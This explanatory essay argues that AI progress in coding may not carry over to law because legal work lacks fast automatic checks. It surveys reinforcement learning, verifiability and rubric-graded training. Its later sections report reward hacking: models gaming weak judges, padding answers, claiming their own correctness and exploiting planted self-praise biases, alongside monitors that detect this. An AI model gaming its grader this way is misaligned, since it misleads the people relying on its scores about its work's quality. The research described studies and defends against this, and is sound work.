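# Why AI progress in coding may not carry over to law and other slow or subjective work

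## The argument in outline

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved faster at programming and mathematics than at most other skilled work. A common explanation is that a computer can check answers in those two fields, often within seconds, for example by running a program's tests. No such test exists for a legal brief or a business plan. Many people who follow AI therefore expect it to improve more slowly at law, much of medicine and other work where results arrive late or depend on judgement. Others expect the gap to close quickly.

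The gap was wide in 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that a set of tests passes. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a best score of 97.0%, and Vals AI, which tests models independently, no longer runs new ones on it because scores have so little room to improve. In mathematics, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on November 20. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude and wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the 17-million-line proof a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved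 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but no human yet fully understands it, as the mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In law, by contrast, the best AI agent fully completes 20.8% of tasks on a strict benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, although it meets 94.4% of the individual criteria.

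These numbers somewhat overstate AI's coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82), mostly tests that required details the task description never mentioned. A model that fails only 15 of the benchmark's 500 problems must therefore pass at least 67 that the reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. It probably passes some of them from memory, since OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the published fixes.

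Some coding work is also hard to check, because tests can't settle whether a solution is well engineered. When Snorkel AI (2026) scored coding agents on taste as well as correctness, three leading models tied for first place at 34.7%. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a similar benchmark, which combines hidden tests with criteria written by a project maintainer. Models have made the most progress on the part of coding that tests can settle, which fits the argument, though FrontierCode's problems are also harder to begin with.

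### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers first set the weights by pretraining. They run the model over trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), mostly written by people, and a training program adjusts the weights to make each prediction a little better. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge and writes roughly as people do.

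Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic scoring procedure called a verifier grades them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how to produce such tasks in bulk from ordinary software.

Their method starts with an open-source project that contains a working feature. An AI agent removes the feature, leaves the rest of the project in order, and describes what the missing part should do. An agent also runs the original code on a range of inputs and turns the recorded results into tests. To check the tests, the system runs them in six fresh copies of the project. They must fail in the two copies without the feature and pass in the four with the original code restored. During training, the model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5,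 receives the description and the incomplete project but has no access to the tests. It makes 32 separate attempts at the task, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it does not.

The training method, known as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares the attempts with one another. In its standard form it gives attempt $i$ the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

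where $r_i$ is the reward for that attempt, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward across the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Suppose 8 of the 32 attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The program makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely, in proportion to those values. If all 32 attempts pass, or all fail, the numerator is zero every time and the model learns nothing. For this reason Ye and colleagues kept only tasks on which a strong model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

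The model trained on 5,545 tasks. One pass through them produces about 177,000 attempts, none of which a person has to grade. Its score on DeepSWE, a separate test of software repair, rose from 10.0% to 21.7%.

To train a model on legal memos in the same way, a developer would need someone or something to judge 177,000 memos. Helen Toner pointed out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, an early statement of the issue, that with human graders a model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to read. Time limits human grading more than money does, and difficult work needs specialist graders. With automatic grading, the main limit is computing power.

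### The premises and the replies to them

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the material for their models to practise most jobs. Programmers leave their actual work behind as text, but for most other jobs the internet holds descriptions and advice. Other writers put more weight on the difficulty of grading work or the delay before results are known. Together, these versions give the argument six premises.

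1. Recent gains came largely from RL with automatic checks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers in a piece for the research group Epoch AI, describe tasks for RL as central to how the leading developers train models, with coding and mathematics first. At Scale AI, which supplies training data to several of those developers, more than half of the training work now involves RL, a company executive told Kantrowitz (2026). Sceptics reply that RL helps mainly by teaching models to think for longer before they answer, which is useful in any field.

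2. Much professional work lacks such checks. No program can run a contract and report whether it will protect the client. But another language model can grade the work against a written list of criteria, and developers already train models this way.

3. Models need far more data than people do to learn a job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. The usual answer is that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so the inefficiency may not matter.

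4. Real outcomes arrive late and are noisy. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same coding task at once, but nobody can replay a court case a thousand times to find out which argument won it, as Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, observes. Even where a long task ends in a clear pass or fail, that verdict is very little information to learn from: less than one bit per million tokens of work, by the estimate in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Patel also supplies a possible way out, which is to train a model to match what it had worked out by the end of a long working session, with no final verdict needed.

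5. People doing high-stakes work need more reliability than models offer. A mostly correct brief that cites an invented case can do more harm than no brief. Harvey, the legal AI company that supplied the tasks for the benchmark above, found that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred. Yet law firms already have senior lawyers review the work of junior ones, and a draft can be worth having long before anyone would file it unread.

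6. Gains made in checkable fields transfer only partly to others. One company founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. On the other side, Toner notes that models trained heavily on mathematics and code have learned to notice a mistake, go back and try again, which helps with almost any problem.

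If all six hold, progress in law and similar work will be slower than progress in coding.

The argument depends most on the sixth premise. If skill at coding carried over in full, it would hardly matter that legal work has no verifier, because a developer could keep training a model on code and it would also get better at law. Toner asked how many other fields developers can learn to grade automatically, and how far skill spills over from the fields they can already grade. She wrote that at least one of the answers had to be favorable to developers for rapid progress to continue.

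The premises about data and delay are meant to rule out a third route. A model that learned as efficiently as a trainee solicitor could pick up the job from a few hundred files and some corrections, without automatic grading. The argument holds only if all three routes stay at least partly blocked, which is hard to defend over a long period but much easier over a couple of years.

### Three kinds of lag

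AI progress in a field can lag in capability, reliability or adoption. Capability is what a model can do, reliability is how consistently it does it, and adoption is how far people and organisations use it. On the legal benchmark, an agent that meets 94.4% of criteria has most of the capability the tasks require, but it has difficulty getting everything right in the same document. Adoption can lag for reasons that have little to do with the model. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that features of the legal system can hold back the benefits even when the technology is capable.

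Confusing adoption with capability leads to bad inferences in both directions. If few lawyers use AI for a job, that is weak evidence that models cannot do it, and a firm that buys licences for all its staff has not shown that models can. The premises about checks, data, delay and transfer are mainly about capability. The premise about high stakes is about reliability, which also affects adoption because cautious users wait.

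A field can also lag well behind coding and still move quickly by ordinary standards, because coding may be the fastest-improving skilled activity there has ever been. On the same legal benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 8.6%, and its November successor scored 15.0% at the same setting. There is no common scale for comparing rates of progress between fields, since ten points on a coding test and ten points on a legal one measure different things. The argument predicts that progress in checkable work will come ahead of progress in other work, but it gives no date by which that other progress will or will not happen.

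### Faster research and a faster economy

People who speak of AI "accelerating" may mean that AI research is getting faster, with AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about that prospect. They may instead mean that the whole economy is changing faster, with AI taking over tasks in law firms, hospitals and factories.

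The six premises apply more strongly to some of these than to others. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so it is relatively easy to check, although choosing which experiments are worth running takes judgement. A person can therefore accept the argument about law and still expect AI research to speed up a great deal, which is roughly Reed's position. He expects an AI system that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at its own tests, but to learn most other jobs only by doing them in the economy, at the economy's pace.

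*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, takes the opposite view to the argument that follows. It also separates the two stages. In the first, a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software ever faster without a matching growth in computing hardware. In the second, AI learns thousands of particular jobs from data about them. But Forethought expects the first stage to produce a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does, so a few months would be enough to gather the data for the second. On that view, the obstacles in law are real for today's methods but would not last long once AI research had sped up.

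## What makes a task checkable by machine

The argument about law depends on what counts as a check. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, gives a strict definition, drawn from work on Terminal-Bench, a set of test tasks for AI agents. A task is verifiable if a program can check it and is almost certain both to catch errors and to accept correct solutions. Suppose the program $V$ gives each attempt a 1 (pass) or a 0 (fail). It can go wrong in two ways:

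$$\alpha = P(V = 1 \mid \text{the attempt is wrong}), \qquad \beta = P(V = 0 \mid \text{the attempt is right})$$

Both numbers have to be close to zero. A program that passes everything never rejects good work, and it is useless.

On hard problems, even a small $\alpha$ harms training. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts and the verifier wrongly passes 5% of the failures, training rewards about five wrong attempts for every right one and mostly reinforces mistakes. The main fault that OpenAI's reviewers found in SWE-bench Verified was a high $\beta$.

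The definition also depends on people agreeing about what "right" means. Bercovich suggests imagining two experts who each read the task description and write a verifier. Any solution that passes one verifier should pass the other. Two engineers could probably achieve this for a function that sorts a list, but two law partners writing programs to accept good settlement letters probably could not. For training, the checks must also be fast and inexpensive, since a model may need hundreds of thousands of them.

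### Wei's law and Karpathy's practice environment

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this into a prediction. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

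- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one takes a few seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse, beyond a bare pass or fail.

"Proportional" is loose, because verifiability has no unit. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This supports the law for tasks that are easy to check, but it is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to check, because, as Wei notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The fifth property seems optional, since the coding model described earlier learned from rewards of 0 or 1. Wei also points out that averaging such results over many problems gives a graded score.

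In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy considers how far an AI can "practice" something and sets three requirements for the practice environment. It has to be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score any attempt.

Wei's list covers how a solution is checked, while Karpathy's also covers how it is attempted. In a negotiation with a real opponent, for example, anyone can read the agreed price off the signed contract in a second, and prices are easy to rank, so the outcome does well on Wei's list. But the model can't negotiate with the same person again as if nothing had happened, so the environment isn't resettable. Wei treats being able to verify solutions as equivalent to being able to build an RL environment, but this case suggests that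 the first is sometimes possible without the second.

Karpathy's list also has a gap, because it allows checks that don't measure quality. A program that grades essays by the length of their words is automatic, and a model could practise against it indefinitely, so it meets all three of his requirements as worded. But the model would learn to use long words. Wei's requirement that the check track quality excludes such a program.

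### Checkable in principle, cheaply, objectively and in advance

Toner points out that whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes an expensive experiment. Her opposite example is writing a poem that must satisfy set constraints. The task has no single right answer, but it is easy to check whether a given poem meets the constraints.

A check can also be easy to run without being objective. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes a proof that no fixed verifier can be perfectly accurate on tasks where people disagree about the right output, which it calls unverifiable. If 70 of 100 editors would accept a story and 30 would reject it, a program that always gives that story the same verdict contradicts at least 30 of them. It could still predict the majority's verdict, and a developer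 might be content to train on those predictions.

A task may also have an objective result that arrives too late to be much use in training. Software tests can run before any customer uses the product. Wei's contrasting example is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. A will is even harder to check, since a flaw may come to light only after the death of the one person who could have corrected it.

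### Why checking can be easier than doing

To check a finished Sudoku grid, a program only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. To solve the puzzle, it may have to try many combinations. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) explains that as puzzles of this type get larger, solving time grows exponentially while checking time grows much more slowly. Checking is no easier than answering when the task is to recall a fact, because a model needs the same knowledge to confirm an answer from memory as to supply it.

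Developers can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a program. The tests for the coding tasks described earlier were easy to produce because programmers had already written a working version. A law firm has plenty of old briefs, but an old brief is a poor answer key for a new case because a very different brief might be just as good and a similar one might be wrong on the facts.

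Checking work can also be harder than producing it. Suppose a legal brief reads well and cites ten real cases accurately, but omits a recent decision by the state's highest court that settles the point the other way. The brief would pass every check on its text. To find the omission, a reader has to research the law again, which is much of the work of writing the brief, and nothing in the text shows where to look.

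The effort needed to check a claim depends on the particular claim, not on the task as a whole. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) makes this distinction using logic puzzles. Within one puzzle, a couple of clues may be enough to refute one wrong answer, while another takes many more. In a legal brief, a lookup can confirm that a cited case exists, but confirming that no other case controls takes a research project.

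Language models make this worse because they write fluently whether or not they are right. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that AI can generate plausible scientific papers, but a checker still has to establish whether they are reliable. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) ranks verifying the output as a harder obstacle for legal AI than getting usable documents or labelling them, partly because a user can see when documents are missing but may not notice a wrong answer that seems reasonable.

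### Some hard cases

Whether a cited case exists is a nearly ideal question for a machine to check if it has a complete database, but free databases in the United States are incomplete. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave AI agents access to one of them, CourtListener, and planted errors in excerpts from real briefs. Most of the models found over 80% of the non-existent cases. But of the 132 genuine citations that returned no result on CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, flagged 65.9% as fabricated, and OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. CourtListener also doesn't record whether a decision is still good law, so a citation can pass the lookup even when the case can no longer be relied on.

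Checking whether a case supports the proposition is harder and requires reading the text, not just looking up the citation, although lawyers mostly agree on the answer. For *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) had three legal analysts label the same ten citations from court opinions, and they were unanimous on nine. He then altered genuine citations and asked models whether the cited text supported the claim. The models caught 93–100% of the errors when he swapped in an unrelated case, but only 37–61% of the errors in court opinions when he changed just the page number, even though the prompt included the text of the cited page. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4.1% of valid citations but accepted 63.5% of citations with a wrong page, a false-acceptance rate ($\alpha$) far too high for a verifier. Stronger models have come out since, so these results have probably improved.

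A program can confirm that a contract contains a liability clause and that the cap matches the agreed figure. But whether the clause protects the client depends on how it holds up in a future dispute, against an opponent who will look for a way around it. If no dispute arises, nobody finds out whether it would have held up. Koenecke and colleagues observe that legal services are difficult to evaluate even after the work is done.

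Settlement advice involves some arithmetic. With a 60% chance of winning $100,000 at trial and $20,000 in costs win or lose, going to trial is worth $40,000 on average, so an offer of $45,000 looks good. A program can check that arithmetic, but it can't check the 60%. If the client settles, there is no trial result to compare with the estimate, and a client who refuses the offer and loses may still have chosen well. One could score a lawyer's estimates over hundreds of trials, but the settled cases would be missing. The advice also depends on how much risk the client wants to bear, which has no correct answer.

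Judgements of short stories are partly predictable. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million real judgements of them, including magazine selections, readers' votes and decisions to accept code. They tried to predict the judgements with programs alone, then with written criteria added, and finally with a model trained on both the texts and the judgements. In creative writing, humour and peer review, 61–85% of the shared preference could be put into words. The rest may be taste that people have but cannot state, although the researchers only ruled out other explanations and did not prove this one.

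Software has the same problem. A design is maintainable if programmers can change it later with little effort, but today's tests don't check how well it will handle changes that nobody has asked for yet. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria and programs missed 8–28% of the shared preference in software engineering, depending on the task.

### One legal matter, step by step

Coding and law each include some work that a program can check easily and some that no program can check. Suppose a customer refuses to pay a supplier $80,000, claiming that the goods were faulty, and the supplier hires a lawyer.

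| Step | Checkable by machine? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the deadline for filing | Yes | Date arithmetic, once the lawyer has settled which rule applies and when the clock started |
| Calculate the debt and the interest | Yes | Arithmetic on known figures |
| Find the relevant emails and invoices | Partly | A program can compare the selection with lawyers' labels, but lawyers disagree about borderline documents |
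| Research the law | Partly | A database can confirm that a case exists, but not that none is missing |
| Decide which arguments to lead with | No | Experienced lawyers would choose differently, and only one choice gets tried |
| Draft the complaint | Partly | Court rules, quotations and sums are checkable; persuasiveness isn't |
| Advise on whether to settle | No | It depends on an unknown chance of winning and on the client's appetite for risk |
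| Negotiate | No | The price is clear afterwards, but nobody can replay the talks |
| Draft the settlement agreement | Partly | Names, amounts and cross-references are checkable; protection in a future dispute isn't |

Koenecke and colleagues similarly distinguish legal tasks, such as document review, research and drafting, from legal judgements, such as assessing liability or a case's prospects. The two overlap because the larger tasks include judgements. In document review, for example, which emails are relevant depends on which arguments the lawyer plans to make. The steps a machine can't check can also be the ones that matter most to the client. A bad decision about settling could cost the supplier far more than a clumsily drafted complaint.

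The same mixture appears across the economy. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used a language model to score 17,951 job tasks from a US government database on how feasible it would be to train AI on them with RL. Physical tasks, 43.9% of those scored, received a zero. The model rated the others on eight dimensions, including how verifiable the result is and how easily software can simulate the setting. Scores varied more between tasks (a standard deviation of 28.9 points out of 100) than between occupations (18.5), but this is weak evidence by itself because averaging always narrows a spread. Stronger evidence comes from tasks that share a description but involve very different work. "Prepare reports" is highly trainable for a statistical assistant, who formats tables of numbers, and much less so for a chief sustainability officer, who has to weigh qualitative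 evidence.

These are a model's estimates, and nobody has tested them by training AI on the tasks. The index also averages the eight ratings, so a task that lacks a check can still score well if its other ratings are high. Mental health counsellors come out slightly above the median occupation, partly because the many physical jobs near zero pull the median down, although the scoring guide uses psychotherapy outcomes as its example of contested judgement. Still, jobs clearly mix checkable and uncheckable tasks, so "AI will be slow at law" is too coarse a prediction. AI could improve at handling deadlines and looking up citations about as fast as at coding, while its settlement advice lags.

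### Can firms make the rest checkable?

The tasks that machines can't check may just be those for which nobody has built a check yet. Karpathy has moved towards this view. According to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy thinks that everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly determines what is automated first. A company that builds a verifiable environment for its own field can train a model there without waiting for the big developers.

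*OpenComputer* (2026) describes a system that creates tasks and checks for agents that operate ordinary software. A generator proposes realistic tasks without first looking at which checks are available. If a task's result can be inspected but no check for it exists, the system writes one. Firms could do much the same in law. Liu and colleagues found that 19.9% of the court opinions their agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which makes page references hard to verify. Better public data would fix that without any advance in AI. Grading against written criteria could cover some of the work that needs judgement. Spangher and colleagues estimate that at least 85% of shared preference in law can be put into words, though their legal data consists of patent decisions, public comments on regulations and votes on a question-and-answer site, not briefs or contracts.

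Splitting work into parts that are checked separately misses qualities that only the whole has. Each paragraph of a brief can pass its own check while the brief omits the controlling case or pursues the wrong argument. Splitting also favours what is easy to measure. When the OpenComputer system looks for gaps in its set of tasks, it prioritises those whose results can be checked reliably. This is sensible engineering, but it tilts the practice towards checkable work. Spangher and colleagues found a related effect in models that predict preferences. The more weight the models put on stated criteria, the more of the unstated preference they lost, and the reverse did not happen.

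Good checks also take a lot of work to build. According to Bercovich, some Terminal-Bench tasks took an author and a reviewer well over forty hours of combined work, even though coding is supposed to be easy to check. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink treat an RL environment as a fixed cost, worth paying only if people do the task often enough. A developer could much more easily justify building one for reviewing standard non-disclosure agreements, which companies sign in huge numbers, than for disputes over a type of contract that reaches court twice in a decade.

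## Rubrics and model judges in place of automatic checks

When no program can check an answer, a developer can have a language model grade it. An expert or another model first writes a rubric, which lists what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. A model judge then marks each criterion met or not met, and the marks add up to a score that replaces a test suite's pass or fail. This method is the main reply to the premise that professional work lacks automatic checks. Researchers have tested it mostly in medicine and science, where programs can't grade open-ended answers either.

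### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as a formula. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. The judge reads the question, the answer and the rubric, and sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and to 0 if it isn't. The reward is

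$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns points by meeting a positive criterion or by avoiding a fault. Dividing the points by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose the supplier's lawyer from the earlier example wants a memo on whether the customer can refuse to pay, and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
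|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the customer had to report faults within a reasonable time | +5 | Met | Met |
| Compares the cost of a trial with the sum at stake | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Cites a case that does not exist | −2 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7 | (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8 |

Memo B scores higher, although most lawyers would prefer memo A. Training on these rewards could make the model more likely to produce everything in memo B, including the invented case. If the last criterion had a weight of −6, memo A would score 0.79 and memo B 0.57. Whoever writes the rubric has to foresee each serious fault and give it enough weight.

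Models can also write the rubrics, which saves the cost of having experts write them, but this has worked less well in law. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tested models that wrote a short rubric before choosing between two legal answers, and found that this did not consistently improve their choices. This is probably because the models wrote generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, while lawyers write criteria about the particular legal issue. A poor rubric can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics cut the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%.

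### Evidence that rubric training works

Several teams have trained small models this way and tested them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations where a model grades the replies against criteria written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues used a strong judge and raised one model's score from 0.214 to 0.316. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) raised another model's score from 42.8 to 47.4 on a 100-point scale. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used two judges together and raised the score on the English part of the test from 0.257 to 0.364.

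Outside medicine, *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a model on prompts with complicated instructions. The average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while the answers became a third shorter. The team also used those 81 prompts to pick the best version of the model, so these results probably overstate the gain slightly.

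*LegalEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that learns to predict court judgments. Part of its reward depends on the outcome, and another part comes from a rubric that grades how it used each of four legal search tools. This design is promising for legal work that ends in a known result, because the rubric can provide some feedback on the steps leading to that result.

These gains are real, but most are on tests that a model grades with a rubric. When Wang and colleagues gave their medically trained model a general writing test, its score fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1.

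### When the judge is wrong

Reward hacking means raising the training score without improving the quality it was meant to measure. To find out how much reward hacking rubric training produces, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions. For each subject they used two judges in turn, OpenAI's cheap and weak GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other training settings the same.

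Every 25 training steps, a panel of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers to 300 test questions. The panel's marks played no part in training. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\, N_t\, J_t}{\sum w\, N_t}$$

Here $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at check $t$ but did not at the previous check, and $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members mark the answer as failing it.

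| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel thought that about two-thirds of the newly credited material was missing from the answers. Yet on the untrained model's answers, the same judge had wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how it will perform in training, because training favours answers that trigger its errors.

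The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. For the criterion "states the deadline for reporting faults and applies it to the customer's dates", a judge might credit a memo that states the deadline but never applies it, one that only implies a deadline, or one that discusses deadlines in general. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

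On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. The researchers also repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion weights, and the share of rejected credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### When the rubric is incomplete

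A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing the model from the strong-judge medical run with the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it graded without the rubric.

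On a seven-point scale, the panel without the rubric rated the trained model's answers as more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). The answers had nearly tripled in length. A plausible reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Rubric writers can easily list ten points that a legal memo should cover, but not every way it might mislead the client.

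The 78.4% figure needs some caution. When grading without the rubric, the panel had instructions to count false claims and to mark down long answers that got several things wrong. These instructions are sensible, but they penalise the kind of answer that this training had produced. No human experts compared the two models, although the panel's marks on individual criteria agreed with experts' marks about as well as human graders usually agree with each other. The conflict was also milder on HealthBench, where the panel, grading without the rubric, preferred the untrained model on about 57% of the questions with a clear winner.

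A stronger judge also reduced this problem somewhat. In medicine, the loss in overall quality was 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science, it was 1.65 and 0.31.

A model also learns nothing from a rubric when all its attempts at a prompt get the same score. In one run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight attempts eventually earned full marks on 41.2% of the prompts. Chen and colleagues note that rubrics are better at separating poor answers from acceptable ones than good answers from excellent ones. That would matter in law, where a competent brief and an excellent one may well cover the same points.

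Much of the expertise is knowing what belongs in the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical criteria in the prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel. Without them it scored 0.25, and training with the weak judge never raised its score above 0.38. The model could already do most of what the criteria required once they were in the prompt. A client who brings a problem to a lawyer does not supply those criteria.

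### Remedies and how much they help

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw the same pattern on different tests. A strong outside judge's scores for their medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's scores climbed to 72%. They suspected that a fixed rubric lets a model raise its score through shortcuts. If "well organised" earns points on every question, the model can learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary.

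Their remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, with the same criteria ignored for every attempt at a question so that the scores remain comparable. For a model with 8 billion weights, ignoring half raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Ignoring 60% did slightly worse than ignoring none.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only $0.5^3$ = 12.5% of the time. The team therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which improved scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

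Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, well above dropout's late average. Most of the results also come from single runs. The team ran ordinary dropout twice in only one case, on medical questions with a 4-billion-weight model. Those runs scored 26.2% and then 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. The science gains look more convincing than the medical ones.

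Stopping at the right moment requires noticing when the model begins to game the judge. Wang and colleagues built a test for this by planting known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It did so sooner when good answers already tended to have the favoured feature. With the self-praise bonus, its HealthBench score fell to 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8.

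The team then gave an AI agent the training logs without telling it about the bias. The best version of the agent detected the gaming in all six runs and estimated when it began with an average error of 20 steps, while simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed it in three. Real judges have several overlapping biases, so detection would probably be harder outside the test. The agent also only detects the gaming, and the developer still has to fix it.

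Other remedies target the judge. Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that the final HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending only on the choice of judge. Averaging two judges did not beat using the better one, but ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which they disagreed most did. Penalizing length cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 42.9% to 0.2%, with no loss of score. Adding more judges is not enough by itself, because judges often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the middle verdict of three judges was less accurate than the best single judge on every test set.

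Developers can also require the judge to quote the passage that satisfies each criterion. *OPD Before RL* added this requirement after its models learned to assert that their own answers were correct, which the judge sometimes rewarded. A quotation proves that the passage exists, though the judge may still be wrong about whether it meets the criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to repair the rubric itself before training starts.

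The gaming experiments all used models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones, and none trained on legal work. Larger models might need fewer shortcuts because they can write better answers, or they might be better at finding shortcuts. Leading developers can also afford stronger judges than GPT-4o-mini. There is good evidence that weak judges cause trouble, but the size of the problem at the leading companies is unknown.

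### Where experts disagree

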